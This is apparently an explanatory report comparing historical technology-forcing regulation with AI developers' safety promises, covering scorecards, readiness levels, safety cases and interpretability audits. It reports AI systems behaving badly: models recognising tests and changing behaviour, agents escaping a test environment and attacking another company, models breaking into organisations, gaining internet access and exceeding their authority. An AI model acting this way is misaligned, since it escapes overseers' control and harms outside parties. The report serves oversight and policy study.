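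Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor of the 1970 law, said it might require industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The law required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy" (quoted in Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*).

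| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Limit in 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limit under the 1970 law | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |
| Limit actually applied in 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| The same, in California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

The law had a narrow escape clause. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the deadline by only one year, and only after finding that the delay was essential to the public, that the company had made every good-faith effort, and that it had shown no effective technology would be available in time. The National Academy of Sciences' findings also could not indicate that such technology was available. By contrast, an AI developer with an escape clause usually decides for itself whether the clause applies.

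William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, rejected five companies' requests for a one-year delay in May 1972. Four of them appealed, and in February 1973 a court told him to reconsider, because it thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. At the new hearings every carmaker claimed catalysts, the most promising technology, were not yet good enough, though Ford and General Motors were less pessimistic and thought they could fit them to some 1975 cars. Ruckelshaus's April decision, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), granted the extra year but set limits for California that he believed carmakers could meet only with catalysts. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so every company would have to learn to mass-produce catalysts but would not have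 to risk its whole output.

Ruckelshaus thought most models sold elsewhere could meet the looser national limits without catalysts. Even so, about 81% of new American cars had a basic catalyst in the 1975 model year, up from none the year before.

Congress postponed the full limits again in 1977. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, six years late. Congress also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram, starting in 1981. A later law lowered it by 60% to the original 0.4 grams by 1994, 18 years late. The carmakers therefore had a point about the dates, but not about the economy. Lee and colleagues cite an EPA estimate that the 90% cuts added $746 to the cost of a car. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

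### How the catalytic converter arrived

A catalytic converter passes the exhaust over small amounts of platinum, palladium and rhodium. In the 1975 version, these metals helped carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Removing nitrogen oxides is harder because it means taking oxygen away, for example in the reaction

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

A three-way catalyst can remove nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide together, but only if the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of petrol by weight. With more air, too much oxygen remains for the catalyst to remove the nitrogen oxides, and with less, too little remains to burn the carbon monoxide. Engineers solved this with an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that continually corrects the fuel supply. By 1981, 69% of new cars had three-way catalysts, fuel injection or both.

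Catalyst specialists did much of the basic work on catalytic converters, and American carmakers relied mainly on suppliers such as Engelhard and Corning. The suppliers could make a lot of money if the law held, so at least some companies in the industry wanted the technology to work. The converters also needed oil companies to supply unleaded petrol, because lead damages the catalyst. Regulators made larger petrol stations sell it. A carmaker that had only promised cleaner cars could not have forced this change.

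The target was easy to measure. Regulators drove a car through a set routine and measured its exhaust in grams per mile. Congress let carmakers choose how to meet the limit. A carmaker needed a certificate before it could sell a model, and risked recalls and warranty claims if the controls failed on the road. The law also allowed fines of up to $10,000, more than the price of most cars, for each car sold in breach of the rules.

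A large penalty is useful only if companies expect the government to impose it. Suppose a carmaker can spend R on research that raises its chance of meeting the standard by d. If it fails, and the government enforces the law, it loses F. If it thinks enforcement has a probability e, the research is worthwhile when

e · d · F > R, or e > R / (d · F)

Suppose R is $300 million, d is 50% and F is $2 billion. The company should do the research if it thinks e, the chance that the government will enforce the law, is more than 30%. Tripling the penalty to $6 billion lowers this threshold to 10%. But the government may be so reluctant to impose such a large penalty that e drops to 5%, and then the research isn't worthwhile. Alaska had the same problem when its only real sanction was to close the pipeline.

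*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005), as quoted in Hudson's *Regulator credibility*, suggests that Chrysler may have invested little because it doubted the government would enforce the law. Ford and General Motors invested heavily. Enforcement also becomes more credible when one company succeeds, because the government can then punish the others without causing a car shortage. By 1973, Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell large numbers of cars with new engines that could achieve very low emissions without a catalyst.

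### The airbag mandate

The US government tried to force another technology on the same companies at about the same time. In 1970, road-safety regulators required cars to protect the people in the front seats automatically from July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. This target was measurable too, because the regulators limited the harm to a dummy in a crash at 30 miles per hour. General Motors ordered 100,000 sets of airbag sensors but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976, then gave up.

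Airbags took nearly 20 years to become compulsory. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the difference to politics and to how the regulators carried out the two policies, rather than to cost or complexity. The EPA could postpone its deadline by only one year, after which any further delay had to come from Congress, whereas the road-safety agency could postpone its own deadline. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from resisting the airbag rule.

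Lee and colleagues object that this treats each technology as ready once a company had introduced it, when getting a complicated system to work well can take years of cooperation between carmakers and suppliers. They counted 2,108 American patents on emission controls and 6,357 on car safety from 1968 to 1998. In both fields patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when the government was less keen on regulation, and rose again in the 1990s. Safety patents increased with the cost of complying with safety rules, even though the airbag mandate had stalled. Patents vary greatly in quality, and the safety patents covered much more than airbags, but the results suggest that regulation can produce a lot of research without producing the promised device on time.

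### California's electric cars

In 1990, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, tried to force a technology that was much less ready. Its rule required 2% of the cars that large carmakers produced for sale in the state to be zero-emission from 1998 to 2000, 5% in 2001 and 2002, and 10% from 2003 (CARB, *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*, 1996). At the time, this meant battery-powered cars. They already existed and their sales were easy to count, but their batteries were heavy and expensive and had limited range.

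In March 1996, the regulator dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% quota for 2003. Instead, the seven largest carmakers agreed to make and sell electric cars (CARB, 2026). General Motors began leasing its EV1 that year, and Honda followed in 1997 with the first electric car from a major company to use better batteries than lead-acid. But in 2000, the regulator's staff estimated that an electric car would still cost up to $20,000 more than a similar petrol car in the programme's early years (Los Angeles Times, 2000). From 1998, the regulator gave partial credit for very clean cars that weren't electric, and the 10% quota never took effect as planned.

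*Technology Forcing*, a commentary published in 1990, the year California adopted its quotas, warned that if a regulator demands too much, companies can count on somebody stepping in to relieve them of their obligations. It recommended requirements strict enough to matter but realistic enough for politicians to enforce, and acknowledged that the right level is hard to know in advance.

The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022) blames the retreat on industry opposition and officials' lack of nerve, not on batteries. It argues that California might otherwise have had as many as 150,000 electric cars by 2003. The political and technical explanations are probably both partly true, since a carmaker that expects the quota to disappear has little reason to improve its batteries.

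People still disagree about whether the mandate worked in the long run. Collantes and Sperling (2008) note in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* that some see it as a failure, while others credit it with starting a revolution in clean cars. Zero-emission vehicles made up 29.1% of new car sales in California in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Daily Bruin (2025), although buyers were then hurrying to use a federal tax credit before it expired. The mandate kept some engineers working on electric cars, and Tesla later earned money by selling its surplus credits to other carmakers. But makers of laptops and phones also drove the improvement in batteries, so nobody can say how many electric cars Californians would be buying without the mandate.

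### Voluntary promises in the car and chemical industries

In 1998, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, voluntarily pledged to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. This was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to emission rules. The average for all new cars sold in the European Union in 2008 was about 154 grams, so the industry had made roughly 70% of the promised cut. The average reached 140 grams in about 2010.

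The carmakers knew many ways to save fuel, including smaller engines and lighter cars. But they had promised an average for the whole association, so a company could sell heavy, profitable cars and hope its competitors would make up the difference. No carmaker had to pay if the association missed the target. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says the failure was already clear by 2006. It attributes the efficient models that finally appeared in 2008 to the coming law, record oil prices and new car taxes.

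The EU adopted that law in April 2009. It limited average emissions to 130 grams and applied to 65% of each company's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015, according to the IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. Each carmaker now had its own limit, adjusted for the weight of its cars. A carmaker that exceeded its limit would pay €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company five grams over would owe €235 for every car it sold. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early. Emissions on the road fell by much less, because the gap between official tests and ordinary driving widened over the same years.

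Carmakers in the US kept a voluntary promise without any fines. In March 2016, twenty companies with more than 99% of the US market agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their cars by the year beginning in September 2022, according to the IIHS (2016), a research institute funded by insurers. All twenty did so, fitting it to over 95% of the vehicles covered (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023).

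This promise required no new technology. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla reached the target in 2018, and Audi and Volvo a year later. The required performance was also modest. A system passed if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call this a shallow commitment. Still, five companies that had the system on fewer than half their cars in 2020 later caught up. Publishing each company's progress every year probably helped, because an industry average would have concealed which companies were behind.

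Chemical companies had the means to keep their promises but did less well. Their American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, in response to the industry's poor public image, and members committed to better environmental and safety practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied about 1,500 chemical companies, both members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996. It compared each plant's toxic emissions with the amount expected for its size and products. Members didn't improve faster than non-members, and seem to have improved more slowly.

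King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Responsible Care had no penalties for poor performance, and the association didn't require independent checks until after the study, so a company could join for its reputation and change very little. But companies chose whether to join, and the dirtiest may have had the most to gain, so the comparison is better evidence that membership was a poor guide to a company's behaviour than that the programme made any company worse. Some members disagreed even with that. Georgia-Pacific told the Duke Chronicle that it still believed in the programme's goals (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

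### Four conditions for forcing a technology

These cases differ from the earlier failures in whether anyone knew the underlying principle, whether outsiders could measure the result, whether failure seriously hurt the company, and whether someone else could supply the solution.

| Case | Principle known | Outcome measurable | Failure penalised | Others able to supply it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
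| Catalytic converter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delivered; full limits 5 to 18 years late |
| Airbags | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Compulsory nearly 20 years late |
| California's electric cars | Partly | Yes | Weakly | Not in time | Early quotas abandoned |
| European CO₂ pledge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Missed, then replaced by law |
| Emergency braking | Yes | Yes | By publicity | Yes | Met |
| Responsible Care | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | No better than non-members |
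| Oil spill plans | For small spills | Only in a spill | Only afterwards | No | Failed |
| Nuclear waste repository | Largely | Yes | By damages | No | Not delivered |
| Volkswagen's diesels | Yes, at a cost | In the laboratory | Once discovered | Yes | Fraud |
| HIV vaccine | No | Yes | No | No | Not delivered |
| Fusion power | Partly | Yes | No | No | Not delivered |
| AI misuse classifiers | Yes | Partly | By Anthropic's own policy | Partly | Delivered |
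| Weight security against states | Partly | Poorly | Weakly | Partly | Not yet delivered |
| Interpretability that clears a model | No | Poorly | Weakly | Not yet | Not yet delivered |
| Evaluations that settle the danger | Partly | Poorly | Weakly | Partly | Not yet delivered |

Penalties seem to matter most when a company could keep its promise but would rather not. The catalytic converter and the airbag differ mainly in the table's penalties column, and European carmakers cut their emissions further once they faced fines. The emergency-braking pledge shows that companies can keep an inexpensive promise without penalties. But no penalty in the table produced a technology whose principle was unknown, and even the catalytic converter was years late. The National Research Council's definition of technology forcing covers only technologies already shown to be feasible on an experimental or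 pilot scale.

Famous cases are a biased sample. Writers on regulation return to the catalytic converter because it worked and the *Exxon Valdez* because it was a disaster, but hardly anyone studies a rule that a legislature quietly dropped. Suppose 25% of attempts to force a technology succeed, and historians write about 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Successes will then make up 60% of the recorded cases, since 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.15) = 0.6. These numbers are invented, and the true bias could run the other way. The table also groups the cases by conditions chosen after the results were known, so readers can use it to decide what to look for in an AI promise, but not to estimate the odds that a company will keep it.

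Misuse classifiers are the AI safeguard most like the catalytic converter, because Anthropic knew the basic method, could test the result and might have had to delay a model without them. Other developers and outside researchers could also work on the same problem.

Protecting model weights from theft by states is harder to classify. Engineers know many of the components such protection needs, but not whether they would stop a state, and if a theft goes undetected, the protection appears to have worked. Chip makers, cloud hosts and governments could supply some of what is missing. A regulator could require them to help, as regulators required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, but a developer's voluntary promise doesn't bind them. Any penalties are weak for this and the remaining AI safeguards, because even where a law fines a company for ignoring its own safety framework, the company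 can usually rewrite the framework first.

Interpretability is more like the search for an HIV vaccine. Universities and competing developers are working on it too, but nobody yet knows how to find unknown flaws reliably or how to measure success. The patent record suggests that a legal deadline might attract money and researchers, but it might not make the discovery more predictable.

The prospects of forcing developers to build any other AI safeguard depend partly on evaluations. Congress could set a limit of 0.41 grams because engineers knew how to collect and measure a car's exhaust. Neither developers nor the few outside evaluators have an equivalent measure of how much a model helps a novice make a weapon. Until evaluations improve, a government can penalise a developer for failing to run a test or for hiding the result, but it can't reliably penalise one for releasing a model that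 is too dangerous. A fine tied to test scores would also tempt developers to cheat on the tests, as Volkswagen did.

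## How commitments are assessed and how to test for missing capacity

Outsiders can check whether a developer did what it promised even without a good measure of how dangerous its model is. Universities and nonprofits have done most of this work so far by scoring what companies publish. They have found promises that companies neglect, but their scores mostly measure disclosure, and a company can publish a plan for something it does not know how to do.

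### Scoring the White House and Seoul commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the phrase described. News reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

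The average was about 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% instead, but this can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and nobody got more than two of the three points. The other five would then have at most 10 points out of a possible 48, or 21%.)

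Companies scored highest on watermarking and similar ways of marking content, averaging 92%, partly because those that make no images or sound got the full score for a promise that didn't apply to them. All sixteen companies also got a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they had joined the same government consortium, though it wasn't clear that anyone shared information about risks there. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

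A zero is just as hard to interpret, because a company might have excellent security and say nothing about it. Wang and colleagues accept that this silence can be sensible, and that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. But they argue that a company that makes a promise in public should show in public how it keeps it. Every security indicator had been met by at least one company, so they think the others could reveal more without helping thieves. They recommend that companies report what they have done six months after making a commitment. This would work well for promises like bug bounties, but for a promise that depends on unsolved research, the report could only list what the company had tried.

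In February 2025, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tracked companies' compliance with the Seoul commitments. Its most basic check was whether each company had published its safety framework. This check is quick and hard to dispute, but a company can pass it without building any safeguards.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses what twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It scores each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard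 aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Some of the criteria deal directly with missing capacity. Stelling and colleagues use the term "assurance processes" for ways of showing that a model is safe when security and protections against misuse aren't enough, for example by establishing that it won't try to cause harm. Mature methods of this kind don't exist for very capable models, so one criterion covers companies' plans to develop them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 25%, which means that a company has begun to think about the matter but gives few details. Anthropic had said that it intended to develop such processes but hadn't explained how, and it was unclear whether they had to be ready before its models came close to a critical level of capability.

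The low mark seems fair, and this criterion comes closer than most to assessing whether a company can do what it promises. But a company could improve its score by writing a better plan. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company has since published a roadmap with dated goals, which might well earn more points. The roadmap would deserve them as a plan, but publishing it did not in itself advance the technology.

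G42 scored well for its security target but poorly for showing that it could meet it. Stelling and colleagues gave its promise to withstand state-backed theft 90%, the highest mark for any company's security threshold, because the target is clear and tied to a level of capability. On a separate criterion, proof that the security measures are good enough for the target, G42 was one of eight companies that scored 10% or less. Anthropic got a lower mark than G42 for its thresholds, partly because it had never defined the security that ASL-4 required. The total score doesn't show that G42 earned credit for promising something it may be unable to do.

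Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that does more than it publishes and overrate one that doesn't follow through. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They say outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also score whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. They argue that companies ought to publish the things the assessment covers, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defence of the low scores, but it gives no reason to trust a high one.

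### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on much more than their written policies. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, harm from current products, governance, and preparation for AI that humans might not be able to control. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades, and no company got higher than a C+.

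| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not covered |
| xAI | Not covered | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Not covered | None published | F |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of standard. The index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, and its experts gave Anthropic a B− in that area. They were judging a newer version of the policy, but the newer text probably doesn't explain most of the gap between a B− and 34%, because they also criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause.

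The experts came closest to judging capacity when they graded existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+. Some reviewers questioned the reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning because "detection is not prevention", so even a tool that worked might not be enough. These judgments are informed opinions rather than test results, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

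They may also have started from similar views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its worries. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul.

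The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does. It doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given what is at stake.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, avoids this difficulty because it is meant to measure only disclosure. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed the criteria, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM came first with 95 points, although Wang and colleagues had given it 53%, with a zero for protecting model weights.

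### Why a published plan is weak evidence of capacity

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a published plan may reveal. Suppose 30% of the companies that promise a difficult safeguard can actually build it. Of these, 60% publish a convincing plan, and the rest stay quiet to protect secrets or avoid lawsuits. Of the companies that can't build it, 50% publish a convincing plan anyway. If a company has published one, the chance that it can build the safeguard is

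(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.34

The plan raises the chance that the company has the capacity from 30% to only 34%, because companies without it can write such a plan almost as easily. If an outside examiner instead set a practical test that 80% of capable companies and 5% of the others would pass, passing would raise the chance from 30% to 87% and failing would lower it to 8%. An assessor of capacity should therefore look for evidence that an incapable company would struggle to produce.

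Disclosure can be enough to let outsiders check a simple system, but a fully transparent AI company might still be unable to show that its model is safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) helps to explain why by comparing AI models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a trade secret, but it is a fairly simple statistical model, so a competent statistician could check it if a court ordered the company to reveal its workings. A leading AI model may recognise tests and change its behaviour, and Rost argues that access to all its weights and training records would not solve this. Rost's wider comparison of six systems of oversight relies on one analyst's ratings, which he offers as hypotheses.

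### Technology readiness levels

Engineers use a standard scale, called technology readiness levels, to describe how close a technology is to working. NASA developed the scale in the 1970s and later settled on nine levels. Each level describes what somebody has demonstrated and in what conditions, so a company can't raise a technology's level by writing a better plan. The right-hand column below applies the scale to a tool for finding hidden flaws in AI models.

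| Level | What someone has demonstrated | Equivalent for a flaw detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A basic principle and a possible use | A model's activations contain some information about its aims |
| 3–4 | The main parts work in a laboratory | The tool finds flaws that its makers planted in test models |
| 5–6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | It finds unfamiliar planted flaws in a full-sized model, in the time a release allows |
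| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting | Auditors use it successfully on a model that is about to be released |
| 8–9 | The finished system passes its tests and proves itself in use | It has a good record over several releases, which other evidence confirms |

The interpretability tools that researchers tested on planted flaws seem to be at about level 4 on this scale. They may be at a higher level for the easier job of explaining misconduct that investigators have already noticed, which Anthropic uses them for before a release. An assessor therefore has to specify the job before assigning a level. The misuse classifiers have been protecting real products since May 2025 and are probably at level 8 or 9.

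The GAO, Congress's auditor, has used readiness levels to study why weapons programmes run late and over budget. It considers a technology mature at level 7, when a prototype works in a realistic setting. One of the worst cases in its 1999 study of 23 technologies was the Comanche helicopter, which the army began developing with several essential technologies at levels 3 to 5. The helicopter's development cost roughly doubled. In a 2006 review of major programmes, the GAO found that development costs had risen by an average of 4.8% when the technology was mature at the start, and by 34.9% when it wasn't.

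Immature technology may not explain the whole difference, because the least mature programmes may also have been the most ambitious. Most of them relied on principles that engineers understood, so they were closer to the catalytic converter than to an HIV vaccine. If anything, a safety promise that depends on unsolved research should do worse than they did. But the levels don't show how long the remaining work will take, because they measure only what someone has already demonstrated, and a technology can stay at level 4 for decades.

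Unlike a helicopter's engine, which has to work in roughly the same air every year, a flaw detector has to work on each new AI model, and the new model may be better at hiding its aims. A detector that reached level 7 on one model might fall back to level 5 on the next, so assessors should record which model a demonstration used and ask for a new demonstration when the models change substantially.

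### How sure is a safety case?

Readiness levels apply to one technology at a time, but a decision to release a model usually depends on several safeguards and tests. A safety case combines these in a single argument. It divides a main claim, such as that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and looking for their weaknesses. They compared this confidence to confidence in a weather forecaster. If past forecasts of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one, a figure that measures the reliability of the forecasts rather than how sunny it will be.

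They took a small part of an argument about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to be true, and asked how sure they would need to be of each to be 95% sure of the whole. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. It works even if the components might fail together:

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.993

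Both methods require 99.3% confidence in each component. If confidence in each were 95%, overall confidence would be only 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. A complete safety case has many more components, and with fifty, each would need about 99.9% confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be this sure of claims about future AI systems, though they note that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

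Multiplying the confidence in each component reveals missing capacity better than a scorecard does. Suppose an argument needs seven components. Six have 99.3% confidence, and the seventh depends on an interpretability tool with an even chance of working. Because the argument fails if any component does, overall confidence is the product, 48%, even though the average is 92%. An assessor should therefore look for the weakest necessary component instead of adding up points.

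Experts often estimate the numbers using the Delphi method, in which they see one another's reasoning and revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so the estimates can be reproducible and still wrong. Barrett and colleagues also propose having outsiders search for flaws in the argument. This seems more useful because it doesn't require anyone to believe the numbers, and because developers are likely to overlook problems in their own systems.

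### Does the person deciding understand the case?

A sound safety case could still fail to inform a release decision if the executive making it doesn't understand the case. AI models can now write convincing safety documents, so a good document is no longer proof that anyone at the company understands the system. In their August 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues propose two additional documents to address this.

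The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the available knowledge is good enough for a particular decision. It includes a list of the simplifications in the safety case, with an argument that each is close enough to the truth. For instance, an interpretability test might treat planted flaws as if they were natural ones. This is known to be inexact, so the document has to explain why it doesn't matter for this decision, or state that it does.

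In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide. This claim covers the safety argument, the system and the setting where people will use it, the consequences of a wrong decision, and why the company is asking this question rather than another. For each, the decision-maker should be able to trace, explain and revise the reasoning, find its weaknesses, and predict what would happen if something changed. Nobody can master every technical detail, so the decision-maker may rely on a specialist for some parts, but has to identify those parts and justify trusting the specialist.

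The most useful part may be a list of what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on each item. An executive who doesn't know how a test works may need only its result. But if the release depends on an assumption the executive only partly understands, the executive shouldn't decide until someone has resolved it or justified relying on a specialist.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write the code for robots that work beside people. Working through the documents led them to change both the design and the argument for it. But the researchers played the roles themselves. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, such as defending the safety case without help from AI, but nobody has taken them yet. A busy chief executive might sign the statement after a short briefing, so an assessor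 would want to see the test results as well as the signature.

### An example: "Interpretability will inform release decisions"

A promise like this would earn a developer some credit on most scorecards, but the developer could keep it as written by adding one interpretability result to a long report and releasing the model anyway. To find out whether the developer can do more than that, an assessor should ask for five things.

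To test whether an interpretability tool helps investigators find flaws, an outside body should plant flaws in some copies of a full-sized model and leave others alone. Some of the flaws should be of kinds that the tool's makers have never seen. One group of investigators should get the tool and another should work without it. Both groups should otherwise have the same access, and only as much time as a real release would allow. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game lacked this comparison, so it couldn't isolate what interpretability contributed.

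**Error rates.** The assessor needs two, for missed flaws and for false alarms. Suppose 10% of models that are ready for release have a serious flaw, and the tool catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm for 20% of sound models. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.35

If the developer would hold a model back only when a flaw is more likely than not, it would release the model even after an alarm, so the tool would not affect the decision despite catching nearly every flaw. The tool's false alarm rate would have to be below about 10.6% to change the decision. The developer therefore also has to state in advance how likely a flaw must be before it will hold a model back.

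Reasonable evidence for these rates would require testing 88 copies of a large model, far more than published tests have used. At 95% confidence, supporting a detection rate of at least 95% takes 59 successful detections out of 59, and supporting a false alarm rate of 10% or less takes 29 sound models with no alarms. Making that many copies would be expensive but probably affordable for a leading developer.

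The tool should pass its demonstration before the developer releases its first model above a stated capability threshold, because a dangerous model may arrive before a deadline set only by date. The developer should also give a date for the next attempt so that outsiders can see whether it is making progress. Anthropic could meet its October 2026 target for alignment assessments with a tool of any accuracy. The assessor should also get a forecast from specialists who don't work for the developer, to allow for the planning fallacy.

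The developer should name a person responsible for deciding what an ambiguous reading means. That person needs the authority to stop a release and should have passed the tests of understanding. Many companies can't yet name anyone suitable. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve frameworks didn't mention an executive in charge of risk, and the Future of Life Institute couldn't establish who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its top executives. Anthropic did best on this criterion because it has an officer responsible for its scaling policy. If the developer needs a partner to run the tool or provide access to a model, the partner should name someone too.

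The developer should state a fallback in case the tool fails its demonstration, arrives late or gives a reading that the developer's specialists dispute. If the fallback is to consider other evidence, the developer should specify which evidence and how strong it must be. The fallback also must not depend on another technology that doesn't exist. Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay a model only in certain competitive situations, so its fallback would be incomplete.

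A developer that could supply all five might rewrite its promise like this:

> Before we release any model above our threshold for automated research, an outside auditor will examine it with our detector. The detector must first have found the flaws in all 59 of 59 flawed models and raised no alarms on 29 sound ones. Our head of safety will make the final decision. If the detector has not passed, or if it raises an alarm we cannot explain, we will not release the model.

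On present evidence, no developer has a detector that would pass, but any of them could commit itself to the last sentence now.

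## What protects the public when a promised safeguard is late

A developer can hold back a model without any new technology. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, mostly because their safeguards had fallen short. Stopping is the simplest fallback, but a developer can also loosen its requirements because a competitor's are weaker, or continue and risk a fine or a lawsuit. How well each option protects the public depends on what triggers it, who decides, and what the developer stands to lose.

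### The stops of 2026

| Developer | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Agents had escaped a test and attacked another company | Some training of its latest models; its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Models had broken into real organisations during tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
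| OpenAI, September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training of its most capable models, and most work in which they use tools | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | A model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | The start of its next model's training; general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for training |

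In August, OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

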